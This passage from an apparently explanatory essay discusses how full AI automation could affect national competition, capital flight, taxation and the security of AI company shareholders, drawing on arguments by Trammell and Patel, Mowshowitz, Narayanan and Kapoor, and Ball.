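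Countries that restrict fast AI systems risk falling behind those that don't. Suppose two countries have equally large economies, and one bans robot factories while the other lets them double every year. If the first country's economy grows by 3 per cent a year and the second's doubles along with its factories, the second will be about 28 times as large as the first after five years. Trammell and Patel warn that a country that attracted the most capital might outgrow the rest of the world combined and threaten anyone who tried to impose sanctions on it.

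Companies could also move production out of a country more easily. A company now needs a workforce near its plant, but robots could work in a desert or at sea. Companies wouldn't have to move their existing machines, because they could build new ones elsewhere. In Trammell and Patel's example, an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If capital earns 5 per cent a year and the investor puts all new investment in the other country, that country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after around a decade. If capital earns 100 per cent a year, this takes a year at most.

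Mowshowitz considers this difficulty less serious. Governments have controlled the movement of capital before, and the strongest powers can force tax havens to comply. He thinks a global tax would be feasible if the main powers wanted one. He doubts whether ordinary voters would have any influence over those powers once those voters contributed nothing to the economy or the army.

Physical limits are therefore most useful before self-replicating factories exist. If a government waits until robots do most of the building, owners will be able to leave, rivals will be growing faster, and the economy will depend too heavily on the robots for the government to shut them down.

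### What a strong state would mean for shareholders

A state that can withhold electricity from an AI company can also require payment for a permit, and one that can inspect every data centre knows what it could tax. Investors who expect governments to keep AI under control therefore have reason to doubt that those governments would leave them the profits.

Trammell and Patel give two reasons why a democracy would find it easier to take them after full automation. It would no longer need to encourage hard work by letting people keep much of what they earn. And since voters tend to regard income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved than wages, a state might be able to equalise it without setting a precedent that endangers personal rights. This is a problem for Assadi's argument that nobody would dare take one group's property for fear of being next.

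Shareholders need a state strong enough to stop an executive or an AI from taking the company, but a very strong state could take most of the profits itself. In an invented example, a weak state has a 20 per cent chance of upholding the shareholders' claims and takes 20 per cent of the profits, so shareholders can expect to keep 16 per cent. A very strong state has a 90 per cent chance of upholding the claims but takes 80 per cent, which leaves them 18 per cent. A moderately strong state, which has a 60 per cent chance of upholding the claims and takes 40 per cent, leaves them 36 per cent. Shareholders would prefer a state that can enforce their claims against everyone else but is bound by its own laws when it deals with them.

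If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, shareholders may get something close to that, since courts, taxes and company law would continue much as before. Their shares would probably be safe, but the slow adoption of AI that protected the law would also delay profits, so shareholders would not become rich enough to buy a galaxy.

Governments may be able to get part of a company without seizing it. Mowshowitz reported in July 2026 that OpenAI, while waiting for the government's decision on GPT-5.6, was talking about giving away 5 per cent of itself, which he called "tribute". If OpenAI did this by issuing new shares, an investor's 1 per cent stake would shrink to 0.95 per cent, and the investor would have no case to bring to court.

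In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball, a former White House adviser, gives practical reasons against nationalising the leading AI companies. Foreigners make up as much as half of their research staff, and a government-run project might not be able to employ them. Taxpayers would also have to pay hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres that many of them dislike. These are good reasons for a government to leave the companies in private hands today, which also protects shareholders. But after full automation, a government that took over an AI company would not need the foreign researchers, and the company's robots could build the data centres.
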